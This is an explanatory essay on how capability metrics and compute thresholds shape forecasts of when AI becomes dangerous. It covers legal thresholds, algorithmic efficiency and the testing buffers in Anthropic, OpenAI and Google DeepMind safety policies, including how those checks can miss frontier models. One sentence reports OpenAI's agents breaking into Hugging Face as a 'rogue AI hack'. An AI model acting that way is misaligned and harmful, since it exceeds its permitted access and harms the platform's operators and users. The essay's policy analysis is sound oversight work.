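# How the choice of capability metric changes estimates of the time left before dangerous AI

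## How the choice of metric enters an estimate of lead time

A lead-time estimate is a forecast of the calendar time AI will take to get from a level of capability that gives warning to a level that is dangerous. The lead time affects how early a government should start preparing, how low a capability level a company should choose as its warning threshold, and whether a safeguard that takes two years to build will be ready in time. When the warning level is today's level, the lead time is the time left before AI becomes dangerous.

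The arithmetic is that of any journey:

$$T = \frac{D - W}{r}$$

Here $W$ is the warning level, $D$ the danger level and $r$ the rate of progress. If a score of 150 on some test gives warning, 180 is dangerous, and the best score rises by 15 points a year, the lead time is two years. All three numbers must use the same capability metric, meaning any number people use to describe how capable an AI system is, whether it counts inputs, test results or wins.

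Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, describes the usual method as picking an indicator, estimating its rate of change, and solving for the date when it crosses a threshold. Costa argues that the date is meaningful only if the target is concrete enough to observe, the measurements are comparable, and the stated uncertainty covers changes in the test itself. These conditions are harder to meet when a forecast combines metrics. Of the 62 AI systems in Costa's audit of public records, only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a result on a leading test of task length. A forecaster who uses one of these metrics for the warning and the other for the danger therefore has only seven systems to work out the conversion between them.

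Six metrics are in wide use. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Effective compute multiplies that number by algorithmic efficiency, the factor by which better methods have reduced the compute needed for a given result since a reference year. Task length, which the Berkeley non-profit METR reports as a "time horizon", is the length, in human working time, of tasks that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Benchmark indices, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, combine results from many tests into one score per model. Elo ratings, which come from chess, are scores whose differences predict how often one competitor beats another. Pretraining loss is a raw model's average error in predicting text it has not seen. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, points out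 that this metric leaves out later reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for succeeding at tasks.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Whether the distance $D - W$ means anything depends on what kind of scale the metric is. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) gives the standard classification, which sorts scales by how their numbers can be changed while the scale still serves its purpose.

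An ordinal scale gives only the order of things. If three pupils score 40, 60 and 80 on a mathematics exam, the third is probably the best mathematician, but the marks don't show whether getting from 40 to 60 took as much learning as getting from 60 to 80. If the school squared every mark, to 1,600, 3,600 and 6,400, the ranking would stay the same, but the upper gap would become 1.4 times the lower one. Squaring positive numbers is a monotone transformation, meaning one that keeps the order of all values but may change the gaps between them.

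On an interval scale, equal differences represent equal amounts of the thing measured. The rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the rise from 20 to 30, and the two rises are also equal in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 68 and 86. But Celsius has no true zero, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Kelvin has a true zero, which makes it a ratio scale. The same two temperatures are about 283 and 293 in kelvins, so the warmer one is about 4% hotter.

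Stevens matched each type of scale with the ways its numbers can legitimately be relabelled. An ordinal scale allows any monotone transformation, an interval scale only those of the form $x' = ax + b$, and a ratio scale only multiplication by a constant. He concluded that we should rely only on statistics that do not depend on the choice between equally legitimate sets of numbers, a rule that *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) illustrates with lengths in inches and centimetres. A monotone transformation does not change the ranking, which case is the median, or the day a rising quantity passes a given mark. It can change the average, the size of every gap and the shape of a curve, so that a straight line becomes an accelerating one. An ordinal scale therefore cannot support the claim that AI progress is speeding up.

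### A toy example

Suppose a quantity doubles every year and has grown from 1 to 8 over the past three years. A forecaster says that danger is as far beyond today's value as today's value is beyond the starting value.

| Years from today | Raw value | Doublings since the start |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 8 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 15 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 64 | 6 |

On the raw scale, today is 7 units past the start, so danger is another 7 units away, at 15. If the doubling continues, the waiting time $t$ solves $8 \times 2^t = 15$, which gives $t = \log_2(15/8) \approx 0.91$ years, or about 11 months. On the logarithmic scale, which counts doublings, today is three doublings past the start, so danger is another three doublings away, at 64 on the raw scale, and the wait is three years.

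The two answers differ because "as far" can mean an equal difference or an equal ratio. Both use the same history and the same expectation that the doubling will continue. They can differ even when the quantity is well measured, such as a count of operations, which is a ratio scale, and Stevens allowed logarithms on ratio scales.

### When the metric makes no difference

Suppose instead that danger is a particular event, say the first day on which an AI system can break into a well-defended network with no human help. Changing the scale does not change the date of that event. If the first system that can do this scores 64 on the raw scale, it scores 6 on the scale of doublings, and the curve reaches both scores on the same day.

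The general form of the lead-time formula shows why. Let $v(x)$ be the speed of progress at level $x$. Then

$$T = \int_W^D \frac{dx}{v(x)}$$

Relabeling the axis by a smooth increasing function, $y = f(x)$, changes each short stretch $dx$ to $f'(x)\,dx$ and the speed there to $f'(x)\,v(x)$. The factor $f'(x)$ cancels when the stretch is divided by the speed, so $T$ does not change. In the toy example, $v(x) = x \ln 2$, and the integral from 8 to 64 is three years. The simple formula $(D-W)/r$ is the special case in which the speed is the same at every level.

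This all holds when one metric is a relabelling of another, but two metrics that order systems differently are not relabellings of each other. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Rescaling the loss axis cannot turn a gap of about zero into a gap of 22 points. If o3 could do something dangerous that GPT-4o could not, that capability would still have arrived on a particular date, but no level of pretraining loss would correspond to its arrival.

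### Where the metric changes the answer

The choice of metric can affect three parts of a lead-time estimate: the position of the danger level, the assumption that progress is steady, and any buffer or trigger that a rule sets in the metric's units.

**The danger level.** A forecaster who has never seen the dangerous system has to place it by analogy, such as one more jump like the last one, or ten times today's level. These are distances on the metric's scale, and a monotone transformation of the metric changes them. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data on 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs steadily with the logarithm of time. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore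 much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold steps. Someone who watched the earlier jump and put danger "one more jump away" would place it at 5 hours if they measured the jump in logarithmic time, but well short of 5 hours if they measured it in difficulty.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss, as a shared metric for AI developers. In a passage that Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. He extrapolates this range from recent progress and writes that he does not know what the capabilities will be. The range is based on distances in loss because nobody can yet tie it to an identified event.

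Even when the danger level is fixed, a straight-line forecast of when it will be reached depends on the choice of axis. Suppose danger is at 64 in the toy example, where the raw value rose from 1 to 8 in three years. At that average pace, it would take another 24 years to reach 64. At last year's pace of 4 units a year, it would take 14. A straight line through the number of doublings gives three years. Progress that is steady on one axis is also steady on any linear rescaling of it, but on no other relabelling, so choosing the axis for the straight line amounts to forecasting how progress will go.

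AI progress can look linear on one metric and accelerating on another. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, looks for a speed-up around the time developers began training models to reason at length. It reports one on other metrics but not on an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted that index best. Epoch AI suggests this is because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working under such tight limits. If so, the speed-up is real for some kinds of task and absent for others.

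A trend can also break on one metric and not on others, as a forecaster working in November 2026 would have found. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the log-perplexity figures OpenAI published for 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A further fall of 0.05 would take more than two years at the old rate and less than four months at the new one. The Epoch index and another capability measure show no such break, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), a Swedish news report on a METR research note. METR hypothesises that models differ in how well they turn additional output into better results.

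A safety buffer is the margin between the level at which a test raises an alarm and the level thought dangerous. It is meant to provide calendar time but is set in the metric's units, so the warning it gives depends on how fast the metric is rising. Suppose the metric doubles every year and the danger level is 64. A buffer of one doubling puts the alarm at 32 and gives a year's warning. A buffer of 7 units, which is as much as the metric rose in its first three years (from 1 to 8), puts the alarm at 57 and gives about two months.

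Revising a metric can change what a rule based on it requires. METR replaced version 1.0 of its time-horizon test with version 1.1, and Costa compared the seven systems that have results on both. One doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. A tenfold margin on the old test would therefore be roughly a sixteenfold margin on the new one, even though the systems' abilities are the same. Seven systems are too few for a precise estimate, but a policy that required a tenfold margin would have to specify the version. Davidmanheim raises a similar problem with limits on perplexity. Developers compute it per token, the fragment of text that a model handles at one step, and Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. That lowers their error per token and makes them appear closer to any fixed limit.

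Capping one capability metric does not necessarily stop progress on the others. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied open-weight reasoning models and measured how fast the Epoch index rises among models of equal perplexity. It rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov doubts that this figure applies neatly to the leading closed models, especially if a cap pushed developers to look for gains elsewhere. But if it did, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress, and a lead-time estimate that assumed the cap stopped progress would greatly overestimate the time left.

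### Lewis's argument that capability has no interval scale

Gregory Lewis argued in a 2026 essay that there is currently no scale for AI on which one more unit always means the same amount of additional capability. Such a scale might make these choices unnecessary. Nguyen and Fithian list the essay among the critiques of METR's method.

His argument is that drawing a conclusion about capability from a number takes two inferences, first from the measurement to the thing measured, and then from that to what people care about. A positive correlation at each step is enough to support a claim about order, so if one pupil beats another on a mathematics test, that pupil is probably better at mathematics. Claims about size need much more. To conclude from marks of 6 and 4 out of 10 that one pupil is 50% better at mathematics, one would need something close to a law of nature at each step, which nobody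 has.

Sometimes a measurement is linked closely enough to an ability that ratios in one hold for the other. A person who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. A stopwatch also measures a footballer's running speed on a ratio scale, but footballing ability is not proportional to speed. It is a mixture of speed, vision, ball control and much else, in proportions that depend on the match. An accurate measurement of speed therefore doesn't show how much better one player is than another at football.

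Lewis finds one failure or the other in every AI metric he examines. Time horizons depend on human working time, which rises steeply as tasks get harder. The spacing of the Epoch index comes from a curve that its makers assume, and Elo has true intervals only in the odds of winning. Lewis does not dwell on training compute, but it fits the same pattern. It is an excellent ratio scale of an input, with a true zero and countable units, but it does not measure how much capability that input produces.

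Lewis's comparison with thermometry shows how the problem might be solved. Mercury freezes and alcohol boils, so each thermometer has a limited range, much as a test has a lowest and a highest possible score. Neither liquid expands quite evenly, so mercury and alcohol scales differ between their fixed points. Physicists gradually arrived at a true scale of temperature by using theory to correct their instruments and instruments to correct their theory. Lewis allows that AI evaluators might do the same, since models do not tire, evaluators can reset and rerun them at will, and the relation between compute and loss is fairly lawlike. But thermometers differed by small distortions, whereas AI metrics differ in the shape of the curve, with one showing a gentle slope where another shows explosive growth. Evaluators also have few counterparts to the freezing and boiling points of water, which anyone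 could use to check a new thermometer.

If Lewis is right, there is no correct way to interpret "as far again" for AI capability, and the question of whether capability itself is growing steadily has no answer yet. His argument doesn't undermine estimates of when a fixed event will happen, because those require only that capability levels can be put in order.

### What an imperfect scale would have to predict

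One could reply that a scale can be wrong about intervals and still forecast well. Stevens allowed for this. He wrote that most of the scales psychologists used effectively were ordinal and that averages on such scales were strictly improper, but he granted these averages "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because they often led to fruitful results. He also warned that the averages are in error to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

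A metric can be useful for forecasting lead time even if each point on it does not represent the same amount of intelligence. However, its future values must be predictable from its past ones, and the dangerous ability must appear at about the same level of the metric in systems that different developers build by different methods. Forecasters can test both conditions on abilities that AI has already acquired. They can note the level at which the first system managed a task, check whether later systems from other developers managed it at the same level, and see whether the trend up to a year beforehand would have predicted the right date. Loss does poorly on the second condition when the models compared are GPT-4o and o3.

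Nguyen and Fithian show how part of such a test works. They hid a fifth of the data at a time, fitted each candidate scale to the rest, and scored how well its probabilities predicted the hidden results. The scale with the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes predicted them better than the straight line in the logarithm of time. So evidence can favour one scale over another even when nobody knows the true unit of capability. However, their result concerns success on tasks like those in METR's collection. The fit doesn't use the AI systems' release dates, so it doesn't show whether the trend will continue.

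Lewis would accept most of this. He notes that football analysts find statistics that predict wins without identifying an essence of footballing, and he advises arguing about specific risks using measures suited to each, such as incidents, insurance premiums and counts of known vulnerabilities for cyberattacks. He objects to treating the chart as a measure of some general quantity of capability. Both sides still face the difficulty that forecasters can check a metric only against abilities AI already has, while a lead time ends when AI gains one it does not have yet. OpenAI's loss figures followed a gently sloping line for more than three years before the slope changed in early 2026, and a forecaster who had tested that line every year until then would have found nothing wrong with it.

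## Training compute: the thresholds written into law

The European Union, California and New York each have laws that use a training compute threshold to separate the most powerful, potentially dangerous AI models from the rest. In the lead-time formula, such a threshold is a warning level $W$, and $r$ is the rate at which training compute grows.

### How developers and outsiders count operations

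A developer can calculate the number of operations in a training run by multiplying the number of chips by the operations each chip can perform per second, the share of that peak the chips actually achieve, and the training time. For example, 25,000 chips that are each capable of $10^{15}$ operations a second, and achieve 40% of that, together perform $10^{19}$ operations a second. They reach $10^{26}$ operations after $10^7$ seconds, or about 116 days.

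Outsiders rarely know these figures. They usually start from the size of the model and the amount of text it learned from:

$$C \approx 6PK$$

Here $C$ is the compute used in pretraining, $P$ the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) active for each token, and $K$ the number of tokens. For every token, each active parameter takes about two operations to make a prediction and four more to work out how the parameters should change. Pretraining a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations, and reinforcement learning adds to that total.

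Legislators like training compute as a measure largely because developers can know it early. California's law, which the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* reproduces, requires the state to consider certain factors when it revises its definitions. These include whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A developer has to reserve its chips before training, when no test score is available. The law accordingly covers anyone who has started training a model and "intends to use" enough compute to cross the threshold. Compute is also hard to dispute because using thousands of chips leaves records, whereas testers can argue over whether a better prompt would have raised a model's score.

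### What each threshold triggers

| Law | Threshold (operations) | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | $10^{26}$ | Publish a transparency report; companies with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | $10^{26}$ | Large developers must publish safety protocols and report critical safety incidents |

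The European threshold, which *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses for its forecasts, is $10^{25}$ operations. A general-purpose model trained with more than that is presumed to pose systemic risk unless its provider persuades the European Commission otherwise. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will.

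California counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. It also considers the developer's revenue. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, only large developers have to publish a safety framework, while those with revenue below $500 million have the lighter requirement of a transparency report.

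New York's RAISE Act began with a more elaborate test. As first passed, it applied to models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations and cost over $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It also covered smaller models trained on the outputs of such a model, a process called distillation, if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to a client alert on JD Supra. The governor then negotiated an amendment, and MultiState reports that the final version adopts California's definition of a covered model, which has no clause on distillation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* also gives the test as $10^{26}$ operations, with no minimum cost. The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according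 to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The figure of $10^{26}$ came from federal policy. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above it, and the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 used it to define which models were subject to export controls. The Trump administration withdrew both in 2025, so the threshold now remains in state law.

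### A tenfold gap in calendar time

The European threshold is a tenth of the American ones. If the compute used for the largest training runs grows by a factor $g$ each year, the time between crossing one and crossing the other is

$$T = \frac{\log 10}{\log g}$$

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of leading models was growing by 4 to 5 times a year. At 4 times a year, leading models would take about 20 months to go from the European threshold to the Californian one, which is ten times higher. At 5 times a year, they would take about 17 months. So a European regulator would be alerted roughly a year and a half before a Californian one.

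More recent hardware data suggests a slightly slower pace. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a collection of its research updated in June 2026, reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, about 3.3 times a year, the gap would lengthen to 23 months. Capacity is only a rough guide to training runs, because a company can use a data centre for many things at once or spread one run over several sites.

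According to another Epoch AI analysis, about 40% of the growth in training compute among the ten largest models at any time came from using more chips. Most of the rest came from faster chips and longer training runs. If a run is too long, a rival that starts later with better chips and methods will finish first, so developers cannot lengthen runs indefinitely and this source of growth will run out.

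Data on recent models are also sparse. Costa found public compute estimates for all 35 open-weight systems in his audit but for only 8 of the 27 closed ones, and for none of the closed systems released in 2026. Estimates of the current growth rate for the leading American companies therefore rely heavily on inference.

### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

That inference was poor for at least one company. In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. He said public estimates had usually been too high. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that many of the models took far fewer, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

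Some of the best models of 2026 used less than a tenth of the training compute that a simple extrapolation from GPT-4 would have predicted. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations. Growth of 4 to 5 times a year from there would have taken leading models past $10^{26}$ in the spring of 2024 and to between $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ and $2.5 \times 10^{27}$ by March 2026.

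Estimates of training compute can go wrong, as a discussion on the forum LessWrong shows. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov wrote that he had put Anthropic's Opus 4 models at $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations, which is what $6PK$ gives for his assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per active parameter. After the disclosure he revised his assumptions to about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives $7 \times 10^{25}$. Both sets of assumptions are guesses, which Nesov tied to the cost of serving the models. Modest changes to both numbers cut the total by a factor of four and moved the models from above the legal threshold to below it.

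Nesov also changed his guess about the number format, which the legal definitions don't address. California counts "integer or floating-point operations" regardless of precision. By his figures, Nvidia's Rubin chips perform 4.4 times as many operations in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one, so the same chips running for the same time could produce very different counts.

Anthropic has not published a compute figure for each model, so nobody outside the company can plot capability against compute for the whole series. Nesov points out that "most" may not include its largest models, Mythos and Fable, which could have exceeded $10^{26}$. But the disclosure still shows that the frontier advanced in 2026 with models that California's threshold would have grouped with much weaker ones.

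### Which way a compute clock errs

Suppose that, with the methods of some starting year, a dangerous model would take $D$ operations to train, and that the largest runs use $C$. Compute grows by a factor $g$ each year. Better methods meanwhile divide the compute needed for the same result by a factor $a$ each year. A forecaster who watches only compute gets the first of these two times, while danger arrives after the second:

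$$T_{\text{compute}} = \frac{\log(D/C)}{\log g} \qquad T_{\text{actual}} = \frac{\log(D/C)}{\log g + \log a}$$

An estimate based on compute alone overstates the time left whenever methods are improving. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow fourfold a year ($g = a = 4$), a tenfold gap that would take 20 months to close through compute alone closes in 10. The error gets larger as compute growth slows. If training runs stopped getting larger, a forecaster looking only at compute would conclude that danger would never come, even though better methods were still bringing it closer. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent gains in capability, which would make the overestimate large.

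A forecaster who never checked the growth rate could also have assumed growth of 4 to 5 times a year when the real rate was lower. This second mistake works in the opposite direction, making the forecast date earlier. The two errors might partly cancel by luck, but the forecaster would still have been wrong about how much compute the dangerous model needed.

The consequences are worse when a threshold is used as an alarm than when it is used in a forecast, because a dangerous model might never cross the threshold. Kaplan thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding $10^{26}$ operations, even without limiting the speed of its own research. Under California's definitions, a company is a frontier developer only if it has trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold. One such model is enough, so Anthropic may remain covered even though most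 of its recent models are not frontier models in the legal sense.

The same error affects proposals for an international pause. backslashN gives the example of Plan A, which would let algorithmic advances circulate openly because inspectors would monitor every computer cluster large enough to exploit them. If dangerous models need less compute than the plan assumes, smaller, unmonitored clusters could produce them sooner, and the pause would delay them for less time. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. If Fable 5 took $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take $10^{26}$, which by the earlier arithmetic would occupy 25,000 fast chips for nearly four months.

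### What the count omits or handles badly

Counting training operations made more sense when nearly all of them went to pretraining. That share was 90% to 99% when the EU drafted its AI Act, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements have since come increasingly from techniques applied after initial training, though larger pretraining runs continue to help.

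Reinforcement learning is one of these techniques. California's law counts it, and backslashN reports that Anthropic's figures include it too. But adding its compute to that of pretraining treats every operation as equally productive. A thousand operations used to reward a model for correct proofs may improve its mathematical ability far more than a thousand used to predict web text, or far less if the model has already learned what it can from the exercises. Two models with the same total compute can therefore have very different capabilities.

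Distillation creates a different problem, because a model's capability comes partly from operations spent training another model. Suppose a company spends $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations on a large model and then $2 \times 10^{25}$ on training a small one to imitate it. The small model might inherit much of the larger one's skill, though its own training run used only a fifth of the American threshold. New York's original clause on distillation would have covered this case. The EU's approach is broader, since a recital to its Act includes the generation of synthetic data (training examples written by a model) in training compute. Regulators must still decide how much of the larger model's own training to attribute to its imitators.

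The count excludes compute used after training. A model can use more operations to write out intermediate steps before it answers, and Bengio and colleagues report particularly large gains from this in mathematics, software engineering and science. Its training total stays the same however long it runs and however many copies are running, so a threshold based on that total cannot detect danger that comes from running the model for longer.

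Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The total compute a company controls may therefore be a better guide to its future progress than the size of its largest training run, which the legal thresholds are based on.

### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds presented them as a rough guide to danger. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler proposed using them to identify potentially risky models for closer attention, such as requiring developers to notify the government and then evaluating the models. The results would help determine which safeguards each model needed. They also wanted regulators to update the thresholds and add other metrics. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, published the same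 year, Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued that the relation between compute and risk was too uncertain, and changing too fast, for thresholds to reduce risk as governments were using them.

Anthropic's disclosure supports Hooker's factual claims. A first filter still works if it catches some harmless models, because the later evaluation will clear them, but it fails if it misses dangerous ones, because nobody checks those again. A filter set at $10^{26}$ now misses models at the frontier. Heim and Koessler's case for updating the threshold still holds, although it is harder to say whether the number should go up or down.

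California's law calls for a definition that fits models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which is a reason to raise the threshold if the largest runs keep growing. But a threshold meant to catch a fixed dangerous ability has to fall every year, because better methods reduce the compute that the ability requires. Leaving the threshold fixed means more paperwork as more models cross it. Kumar and Manning forecast between 103 and 306 models above $10^{25}$ operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above $10^{26}$. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run to date would catch only about 14 to 16 new models a year. That would keep the workload steady, but it would miss any dangerous ability that smaller runs had become able to produce.

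The California Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on the definitions by January 1, 2027, and make new ones every year after that. The state may also rely less on the threshold. In November 2026 the Governor announced recommendations that include baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training and deployment (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). California's choices are likely to matter elsewhere, since SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, as *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) notes. The paper also says that California still has to settle which companies to cover as it implements the law.

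Even a well-placed compute threshold determines only whom a law covers. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Legislators had narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to the Assembly's analysis.

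机器之心 reports that Anthropic has called since June 2026 for a threshold of $10^{25}$ operations for large developers. This would probably bring many of the models it disclosed back under the law, though not necessarily those trained with far fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. The fix would be temporary. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of four each year, they would offset the tenfold reduction in the threshold in about 20 months.

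## Effective compute: the safety buffers of the AI companies

Effective compute adds better methods to the count of operations:

$$E = C \times A$$

Here $C$ is training compute and $A$ is algorithmic efficiency relative to a reference year. If developers in 2026 need only a quarter of the operations they needed in 2025 for the same result, $A$ has risen from 1 to 4, and a 2026 run of $10^{25}$ operations counts as $4 \times 10^{25}$ in 2025 terms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind used effective compute in their first safety policies. It helped determine when they would test a model for dangerous abilities and, at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, how far below the dangerous level to set the warning threshold.

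### Estimating algorithmic efficiency

A developer can count $C$ but has to infer $A$. One way is to compare an older and a newer model with equal results and measure how much less compute the newer one took. This is difficult because the largest models usually also have the newest methods, so it is hard to tell how much of an improvement came from size and how much from methods.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, separated the two by using families of models that Meta had trained in several sizes with the same methods. Within a family, differences in capability should come from compute alone. They assumed that

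$$S = k \ln C + b$$

where $S$ is a capability score fitted from 38 benchmarks, $k$ is the gain from more compute, and $b$ is the quality of the methods. Three Llama families, with four models each, gave an average $k$ of 0.168. With that value fixed, they worked out $b$ for the leading models of each period and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about six, each year.

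This estimate is sensitive to $k$ because $k$ is in the denominator of an exponent. The Llama 2 family has a $k$ of 0.20, which gives about fourfold progress a year, while Llama 3.1 has a $k$ of 0.12, which gives about twentyfold. The full range is from a factor of 1 a year, meaning no progress, to a factor of 50. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

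Other estimates differ partly because they measure different results. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and another group of colleagues measured models' error in predicting text and found that the compute needed for a given error halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a little under threefold progress a year. Benchmark scores also reflect improvements made after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning, so they should give a higher figure. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) used task length and got about 3.5-fold a year.

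$A$ may also have no single value for a given year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested well-known innovations in small models. Together with results from the literature, these accounted for less than a hundredfold gain over a period in which the 2024 estimate implied a 22,000-fold gain. They traced much of the difference to the switch from the LSTM, an older type of neural network, to the transformer, whose advantage grows with compute. An advantage that grows as $C^{0.2}$, for instance, is more than six times larger at $10^{25}$ operations than at $10^{21}$. Ho and colleagues' equation cannot capture this because it keeps $k$ the same for old and new methods. They acknowledge the problem but had too little data to test it.

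### The testing rules of 2023 and 2024

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic (2023) committed to testing its models after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even during a training run. It would also test every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. If a model triggered a warning in these tests before the necessary safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training.

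The policy aimed for a sixfold buffer between the alarm and the dangerous level. The buffer had to be larger than the testing interval because a model can pass the alarm level just after a test. Suppose the alarm is at 100 units of effective compute and danger is at 600. A model tested at 99 units doesn't set off the alarm, and under the fourfold rule its next test comes at 396. That test sets off the alarm, but the dangerous level is still about 1.5 times higher, which leaves some room to continue training while the evaluators finish their work.

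Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024, aimed for a test at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. As a buffer, the company wanted to be confident that a model would trigger a warning before coming within a factor of six of a dangerous level. With the same numbers, a model tested at 99 could reach 594 before its next test. The warning would come just before the dangerous level of 600, leaving almost no time to act on it.

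OpenAI planned to test more often. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a draft published in December 2023, called for tests often enough to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. Because some safeguards, such as stronger security, take a long time to build, OpenAI also planned to forecast risks so it could start early enough. In one of the draft's hypothetical scenarios, staff discover a much better way of prompting a model, revise their projections, and conclude that a model still in training will reach "critical" cybersecurity risk within six months.

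### Converting the steps into months

The earlier formula for compute and methods improving together also converts these steps into months, with the size of the step in place of $D/C$. The table uses fivefold growth in compute, the top of the range Epoch AI estimated in 2024, and also shows the case where compute stops growing.

| Rise in effective compute | Compute ×5, efficiency ×3 | Compute ×5, efficiency ×6 | Compute flat, efficiency ×6 |
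|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold (OpenAI) | 3.1 months | 2.4 months | 4.6 months |
| Fourfold (Anthropic) | 6.1 months | 4.9 months | 9.3 months |
| Sixfold (Google DeepMind) | 7.9 months | 6.3 months | 12 months |

Kaplan's disclosure about the 2026 Claude models made the last column more realistic. Uncertainty about efficiency matters at least as much as uncertainty about compute. Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50 for the factor by which efficiency grows each year. With compute growing fivefold a year, a fourfold step in effective compute could therefore take from 3 to 10 months.

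Anthropic's three-month rule was stricter than its fourfold rule if progress was smooth. In the first column, Anthropic's sixfold buffer lasts 7.9 months. Under the fourfold rule alone, up to 6.1 of those months could pass before a test detected that the model had crossed the alarm level, leaving as little as 1.8 months to respond. Testing every three months would leave at least 4.9 months.

But effective compute rises much faster than this within a single training run. Suppose a 116-day run, like the one described earlier, uses the same methods as the company's last model and ten times as much compute. It matches the last model's total after about 12 days and reaches six times that total after about 70. If the last model was just short of the alarm level, the sixfold buffer lasts 58 days, so a test every three months could miss it entirely. The fourfold rule would require a test on about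 day 46. This calculation assumes that a half-trained model is equal to a finished one with the same compute, which is only roughly true. Anthropic noted that performance might not rise linearly with compute partway through training, and that models tested at that stage would lack some later fine-tuning.

### Why a fixed buffer shrinks when progress speeds up

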